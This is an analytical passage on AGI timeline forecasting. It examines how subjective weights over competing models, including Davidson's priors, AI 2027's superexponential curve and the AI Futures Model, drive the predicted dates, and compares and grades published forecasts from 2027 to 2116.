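If all four priors start with equal weight, the failures cut the weight on Laplace's rule to less than 1% and leave the others with 25%, 35% and 39%. The record rules out an extreme prior but does little to distinguish between the reasonable ones. Davidson chose among those by looking at how often other ambitious technologies had succeeded, and describes the choice as highly subjective.

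The report then takes a weighted average over different definitions of a trial. With a first-year chance of 1/300, counting calendar years gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting researchers' working years gives 8%, and counting growth in computing gives 15%, because research effort and computing were both rising quickly. For his central estimate of about 8%, Davidson gives each definition an initial weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. His low and high estimates are 1% and 18%.

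Davidson set these weights by intuition. Switching from the low to the high set of weights, with the same three results, raises the answer from about 4% to about 10%, so the rest of the spread comes from other inputs, especially the first-year chance. Davidson meant the forecast only as a starting point and deliberately left out evidence about how close AI has come, which is now the most important evidence.

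Weights can be harder to see when a forecaster draws a parameter from a range. Forethought sampled λ/β log-uniformly between 0.4 and 3.6 and found a roughly 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. That percentage follows directly from the ends of the range. If the upper end were 2.4, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for image recognition, the chance would be 49%.

Forethought describes its result as falling between the views of sceptics and those of people who expect extremely rapid progress. The simulation averages over a range of parameter values, but every run sets σ, the ease of replacing experiments with thinking, to 1. Whitfill and Wu found that a σ below 1 almost certainly rules out an explosion from software alone, so a forecaster who gave even odds to σ being below 1 would roughly halve the chance of lasting acceleration.

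### A weight that fixes the median

The best-known dispute about such weights concerns AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its accompanying forecasting model estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that matches the company's best engineer at any coding task while being much faster and cheaper. The simpler version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. It started at 15 minutes for an 80% success rate, and the first doubling took about 4.5 months.

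The forecasters put 40–45% of the weight on a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then add up to

4.5 months / 0.1 = 45 months

after which the time horizon is infinite. In the terms used here, *s* is about 0.15.

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objects that this date depends neither on how capable AI is now nor on how capable a superhuman coder must be. A horizon of a nanosecond would reach infinity just as soon. One reader tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median forecast moved only to 2035. At a steady 4.5 months each, the 36 extra doublings would have taken 13 years by themselves.

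Critics argued that the weight on this curve largely determined the headline date. If 45% of the probability falls early, the forecast reaches its median once the other models add another 5 percentage points. Those models have a combined weight of 55%, so the median of the whole forecast is roughly their 9th percentile. With a weight of 20% on the fast curve, it would be their 38th percentile, and with no weight, their 50th. Changing this weight can therefore move the median by years, even if everyone agrees about the models themselves.

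titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. One curve gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gives a horizon of a few months. The difference in fit was negligible, so Bayesian model averaging would leave their weights almost unchanged.

The forecasters defended the curve in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They now think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above 45%, for two reasons. First, an AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if such a system is possible with a finite amount of computing, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. Second, long tasks depend mostly on planning and correcting mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings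 should be easier.

The first argument supports an asymptote somewhere on the curve, but it doesn't show that doublings were already getting shorter when tasks took 15 minutes. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, suspects that the effect becomes substantial only when tasks take weeks or months. If he is right, a mixture over when the acceleration starts would fit better than a curve that accelerates from the first day.

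Their answer to the nanosecond test is more convincing. They tie doubling time to the level of ability, so a lower starting point should mean a slower first doubling. By this rule, a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years to double for the first time and 163 years to reach infinity. The test lowered the starting horizon but kept the original doubling time, which no longer made sense. But the date still depends on the 10% figure, which the original model treated as certain. At 5%, the horizon would reach infinity in 90 months instead of 45.

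Corrections to the model after this and other criticism moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The model's successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original.

The shape of the curve matters just as much in the successor. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), reports that the parameter controlling whether doublings get shorter could move the successor's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to pin this parameter down, and built a model that does without it. Others reject the fast curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal's critique, mentions setting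 its probability to about zero. Informed readers of the same evidence have chosen weights from about zero to more than 45%.

### When every model on the list is wrong

The weights in a mixture add up to 100%, so evidence against one model raises the weights of the others, even if all the models are false. For example, if software had a ceiling below a millionfold gain, the mixture of the two laboratory models would still assign a 100% probability to a millionfold gain by year 75.

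A forecaster can partly fix this by reserving some weight for "none of these", as Davidson did for the possibility that AGI is impossible. If the forecaster reserves 20% for a millionfold gain never happening, the chance of one by year 10 falls from 50% to 40%, and the chance by any date is at most 80%. But a general "none of these" hypothesis makes no predictions, so the forecaster cannot use the formula to revise its weight and has to guess how much to reserve.

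Adding a model with a different structure is a better test of the fast forecast. Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not use an accelerating time horizon. It also assumes that people always do some of the research tasks and that work on one task cannot replace work on another. Both assumptions slow progress, but in the median run AI still automates 99% of AI research in 2032. This suggests that the fast forecast does not depend entirely on an accelerating time horizon. If it did, removing that assumption should have made the date much later.

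The check is only partly independent, because Kwa took many of the inputs from other forecasting models and from asking around. This problem is common. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's earlier takeoff model and Epoch's GATE model both estimated the computing that AGI needs with the method Ajeya Cotra had used in an earlier forecast. Treating the three as independent would count one estimate three times. Freeman and Groom correct for the same problem by treating 2,000 economists as 12 independent ones, though they had to assume the number 12 because they couldn't tell from the survey how similar the economists' errors were.

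The weights are still subjective, but the AI 2027 forecasters reply that people have to choose them anyway. For example, law school costs a great deal now and pays off over decades. Someone who enrolls as if AGI won't arrive soon is in effect giving it a low probability, even if they refuse to put a number on it.

Many decisions also need only a rough weight. If preparing for the fast model costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage if that model is true, preparing is worthwhile at any weight above 5%. Forecasters who give the model 20% or 45% would then both prepare, but one who gives it zero would not.

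## Whether published forecasts agree

The published forecasts that someone might combine in a mixture range from 2027 to 2116. Some of that range comes from real disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The rest arises because forecasters were predicting different events, or wrote years apart and had different data.

The newest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that published AI 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI will probably take over AI research during 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave medians in April 2025 of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for an AI that could take over only the coding. Several older dates in the table come from a review of earlier work in the AI Futures Project's post on its December 2025 model. "History" marks a date that its author or newer data have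 replaced.

| Author and year | What drives progress | Event dated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1998 | A jump to a new growth mode | An economy that doubles within days or weeks | Within about a century |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Computing power, compared with the brain's | Human-level AI; the singularity | 2029; 2045 |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output that raises its own growth rate | Infinite world output | 2047 |
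| Cotra, 2020 | Computing and algorithms, compared with what training a brain would take | AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2050 (history) |
| Davidson, 2023 | As Cotra, with AI doing a growing share of the research | AGI | 2040 (history) |
| Epoch AI's GATE, 2025 | As Davidson | AGI | 2034 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Length of the coding tasks AI can complete | Superhuman coder | 2028, 2030 and 2033 (history) |
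| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Coding ability, then research judgement | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) (history) |
| Kwa, 2026 | Computing, staff and a rising share of automated tasks | AI doing 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The December model and simpler trends, fitted to METR's findings | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | 2027 |

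Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. That is one reading of some of the evidence rather than a new median, but it is much earlier than 2050. Davidson's 2040 date came from a model that assumed slower progress in computing and algorithms than has occurred. With newer figures, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Lifland and colleagues also cite a toy model of his that gives superintelligence in about a year, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

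### Different events and different questions

Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity are consistent because they refer to different events. The gap between two dates in a 2023 survey of AI academics is harder to justify. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions.

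The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term AGI and instead forecasts dates for a series of milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. A *superhuman AI researcher* makes the human researchers dispensable as well. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the November forecast, the superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027, but the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 is 35–65%.

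Forecasters also summarise their uncertainty in different ways. The year in AI 2027's title was one of the most likely single years in the group's models, while the medians were one to six years later. The medians come after the most likely year because the later part of the distribution stretches over many decades. In December 2025, for example, Lifland gave a 10% chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

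Forecasts also differ in their political assumptions. Since August 2026, the group has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible, while someone betting on a forecasting site has to guess whether anyone will slow them down. Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore give different dates. This difference could matter a great deal, since The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

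### How the AI Futures Model gets to a date

The model starts from the leading company's computing and human staff, and assumes that both will grow more slowly in future. From these it calculates effective compute, which is training computing multiplied by software efficiency. More effective compute makes AI more capable, more capable AI speeds up research, and faster research raises software efficiency. The calculation has three stages:

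1. *Coding.* AI takes over more and more of the programming, so researchers can set up experiments faster. The gain is limited because the experiments still need chips. This stage ends with the automated coder.
2. *Research taste.* AI gets better at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when its taste matches that of the best human researcher.
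3. *Self-improvement.* People no longer contribute, and progress depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas run out.

In the median run of the December version, taste alone would not sustain an acceleration. With coding ability and computing power held fixed, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to an *s* of about −0.26. The doublings get shorter in 38% of runs. Superintelligence can still arrive quickly in the other runs, because computing power keeps growing.

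The forecasters run the model many times with different parameter values, some based on data and the rest on intuition. Then they adjust the result by hand. Lifland moved his December median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

The hardest part of the coding stage is deciding how capable an automated coder has to be. The first version used METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what length of task would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other measures, the leading company's revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. They trust the speed-up most. In a simplified version of this method, the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles at a steady pace:

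months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂(gain needed / gain today)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the speed-up minus 1). The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table counts from August 2026 and changes one estimate at a time.

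| Speed-up today | Doubling time of the gain | Speed-up needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

All the alternative values appear in the same post. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4. The low end of a METR study is 1.04, which is also roughly the lowest value that Kokotajlo considers possible. Today's gain, the speed-up minus 1, is 3 under the first estimate and 0.04 under the second. That is a 75-fold difference, but the resulting dates are only about two and a half years apart.

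### What moved the medians

The group's dates first moved later, mostly because the forecasters changed their minds about the model. With central parameter values, AI 2027's time-horizon method gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, while the December 2025 model gave December 2031. About two of the five years were added because the forecasters expected AI to help less before it could do all the coding. New parameter estimates, slower growth in computing and staff, and the computing needed for experiments each added about one year.

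In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and moved Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. The August update changed little. METR's November report on Anthropic had a much larger effect. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027.

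METR had put the pace at about twice its old level, with AI behind 80% of the increase, and Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. They responded by trying several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
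|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in workers' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |

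The February date is the least convincing because it is based only on the runs that matched the observation, which assumes that one of these rare, fast runs was right. The observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, so the model may be wrong instead. Lifland and colleagues also looked for errors in the model but could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

Requiring the runs to also match the May multiple of 1.2 moved the predicted date later. A gain that rises from 0.2 to 0.7 between May and November doubles every 3.3 months, which is already fast. Runs that match only the November figure typically grow even faster, so they probably overstate how steep the trend is.

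The 1.7 figure is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.2 times. According to Mowshowitz's earlier post on the report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a result at the bottom of METR's range would be little surprise.

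### How fast progress would be after automation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought begins when AI can do all AI research. Its three parameters are the returns to research, the distance to software's limit, and the initial speed-up, which is how many times faster software improves once AI does the research. The initial speed-up ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

One published forecast gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years do.

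An eightfold initial speed-up does not guarantee eight years of software progress in the first year, because the pace starts to change immediately. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year and automation makes it grow eight times as fast. If software is far from its limit, the first year then brings:

| *s* | Years of software progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 19 |

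The result depends as much on *s* as on the initial speed-up.

The AI Futures Model measures takeoff from an earlier point, the automated coder, so it includes the time AI takes to acquire research taste. In December 2025, Lifland's version gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three. He raised these estimates by hand to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. The August update lengthened takeoffs somewhat by including the time companies need to train a new model before they benefit from a better method.

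In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their conclusion is similar to Davidson and Houlden's but not fully independent of it, because Anton Korinek, one of the 22, also wrote the network model of research sectors with Davidson and Houlden.

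Chan and colleagues present the explosion as a possibility that governments should prepare for, and one that could happen only after full automation. Someone who doubts that AI will automate research before 2040 could still accept everything they say about the months after automation.

### The slower views

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for economic growth over the next 10 to 15 years and rates above 10% extremely unlikely. People at AI companies have suggested much faster growth. Amodei has mentioned 10–15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect the economy to double in the 2030s, perhaps repeatedly.

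Moll and Imas recommend starting with how rich people will be at a future date and working back to the growth rate that implies. Someone who thinks people will be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. An economy that doubled every year would be almost 33,000 times as large after 15 years.

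They accept that growth theory allows an explosion once machines can replace workers. But for this to produce double-digit growth soon, they argue, five assumptions all have to hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on things that still need human labour or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
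- Cyberattacks by AI do not destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology itself grow explosively.

If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about a third. They probably aren't independent, since fast automation of research would make fast automation elsewhere more likely. Still, four of the five concern the economy outside the laboratory, which most growth models of AI research leave out.

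Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun, so they do not contradict a 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher. They disagree with forecasts of output, such as an extrapolation that the AI Futures Project gives some weight. In it, the revenue of frontier AI companies starts at about $20 billion, grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That would be most of the world economy, which is hard to reconcile with growth of 5%. The forecasters themselves note that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

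In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disagrees with forecasts of fast progress in AI itself. He finds that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's time horizon predicted. He thinks benchmarks mislead because they favour tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier.

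Here the two sides are forecasting the same thing, but they draw on evidence from different companies. Naam uses almost no Anthropic data, because he thinks Anthropic has not released enough detail, while the November forecasts rely heavily on Anthropic. AI could be speeding up Anthropic's research more than OpenAI's, or OpenAI's task records could reflect the messiness of real work better than Anthropic's test scores do. Outsiders can't tell which, because so much of METR's evidence is redacted. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones complains that the METR report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

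Other disagreements are smaller than they sound. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", while the AI Futures forecasters put it somewhat above 50%. A planner would do much the same with either number. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combined estimate from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. That date was earlier than Lifland's median for full coding automation at the time.

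### Forecasts that share their evidence

Many forecasts use the same evidence, so the table sorts them by what they mainly rely on. It gives their dates as first published and adds older forecasts by Moravec and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

| Main evidence | Forecasts | Range of dates |
|---|---|---|
| World output over thousands of years | Hanson, Roodman | 2047 to about 2100 |
| Computing power compared with the brain | Legg, Kurzweil, GATE, Davidson, Moravec (1999), Cotra | 2028 to 2050 |
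| Recent benchmarks and data from laboratories | The November 2026 methods | February 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Opinions of academics and bettors | The 2023 survey, Metaculus and Manifold | 2030 to 2116 |

The dates from the November methods differ by less than a year and a half, while the earliest dates in the four groups span 20 years. The agreement within the November group is weak evidence, because the same people chose the methods and applied them to overlapping data, much of it from Anthropic. If Anthropic's pace rose for some temporary reason, most of the dates would be too early.

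Similarly, in August, Kokotajlo noticed that methods based on time horizon, revenue and coding speed-up all gave basically the same date for an automated coder, which made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and each method used the same model of computing and research. The forecasters admit in the update that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

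Changes in a forecaster's own median are a better guide to the uncertainty. At the end of 2025, Lifland forecast full coding automation in mid-2032. Less than 11 months later, he expected a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. This shift of about five years is more than three times the spread between the November methods, and later revisions could reverse it.

The forecasts based on the brain share a method but differ by up to 22 years, partly because they use different assumptions about what to compare with the brain and how fast computing would grow. Newer inputs alone moved the date in Davidson's model earlier. This shift is some of the better support for an early date, since the model bases its requirement for AGI on the brain and not on benchmarks or Anthropic's records.

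The economic-history group gives much weaker support for an early date. With Roodman's *s* of about 0.55, world output would have to have been growing at almost 7% a year in 2020, when he published, to reach infinity by 2047. Starting from growth of about 3%, the rate of the 2010s, would put the asymptote around 2080. His model includes random shocks, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that his date depends on an acceleration that the recent record does not show.

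The forecasts do not agree on a date. Most of those that use recent data on AI give dates between 2027 and the early 2030s for when AI might take over AI research. This agreement is real, but it is limited because the forecasters borrow inputs from one another. There is no similar agreement on how fast progress would be afterwards or when the wider economy would take off.

### Forecasts that can already be checked

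Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040, and the original prediction turned out to be wrong.

Kokotajlo has a better record. In 2021 he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write that scenario, describes the 2021 forecast as largely right. Two of the errors it lists were events that Kokotajlo predicted too late. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The rise in AI-written propaganda that he expected had not appeared.

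Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario, AI 2027, on its measurable predictions. They estimated that progress on these measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of every category, gave a higher first estimate, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90% and counted the scenario's account of China in mid-2026 as a miss, because China does not seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort.

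One important measurement in the grades, how much AI speeds up research, is also unstable. In August, it was far behind most of the scenario's other measures. In November, after METR's report, the same forecasters put it five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change may be a real acceleration between May and October. But the earlier figure was mostly the forecasters' own estimate, so the change may also reflect how little evidence they had.

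Several of these forecasts can be checked soon. The November forecast will have missed if no company has a superhuman AI researcher by January 2028 and nobody has deliberately slowed down. One miss would not refute it, since the forecasters gave that outcome a substantial probability. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028. Since 2001, Legg has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and Kurzweil's date is 2029. Moll and Imas have bet that growth in American output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They could win even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, as long as the rest of the economy changes slowly.
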